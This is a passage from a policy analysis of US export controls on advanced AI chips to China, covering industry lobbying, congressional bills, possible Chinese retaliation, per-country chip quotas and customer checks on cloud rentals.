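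In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. The act would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were again asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions.

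By December Nvidia's position appeared to have changed. Banks told Huang at a Senate hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it". Some opposition remained outside the company. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) argued that Congress should pass the defence bill without chip provisions that he thought would harm the American industry.

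The White House's position is less clear. Trump's administration opposed the 2025 bill and then licensed H200s for China, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November limit on rentals. Banks describes the AI Overwatch Act as Trump's own policy, which could make it easier for Trump to accept. Senate Democrats also publicly pressed Trump not to trade away the controls when he met Xi Jinping in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

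China could respond by restricting exports that American manufacturers need. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on rare earths, less than two weeks after BIS extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. The two governments suspended both measures the following month. China could make the same threat over the MATCH Act, which would hurt its chipmakers more than another ban on Blackwell chips, because it already cannot buy them. It has less reason to retaliate over limits on H200s, since it is restricting imports of them itself.

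### Quotas and customer checks

Congress or BIS could also limit how many chips each country or company receives. The UAE's reported one-year allowance is about 25 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let most middle-tier countries receive over three years. A quota limits how much compute could reach China even if a buyer is dishonest and every inspection fails. Washington could also offer to raise the quota if a buyer improved its security.

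A simple national quota, however, treats chips that Amazon runs in Riyadh the same as chips that Humain runs there, and a low one may offend a government whose help Washington needs. The Biden rule reduced the first problem by letting approved American cloud companies build beyond the national quotas. A limit on the chips G42 controls would be easier to justify than one on the whole UAE, and it could be set at the one-fifth share that G42 reportedly already expects. The fear that such a limit would push the UAE to Huawei is a weak objection for now.

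Customer checks by cloud providers cover chip rentals, which quotas on chips may miss. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training very large models, but it left office without finishing the rule. Such checks could close the gap that lets Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States. BIS's November rule already requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

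The cost would fall on companies that profit from renting out as much capacity as possible, so some might not check their customers carefully. Honest providers could lose business to less careful ones, and legitimate customers may object to revealing their owners or how they use the chips. A provider also cannot see what a customer rents elsewhere, so a customer could rent just under the November limit from each of three providers and get about 2,280 H100s in total. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on fewer chips, 2,048 H800s, which also have slower links between them.

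Splitting the work this way would be awkward for a single training run, because the chips need fast connections to one another, but easy for running a finished model or many small experiments. If providers had to report large foreign customers to BIS, the agency could add up their rentals and look for common owners. It would then need enough staff to investigate the results, as well as cooperation from countries where companies can keep their owners secret.
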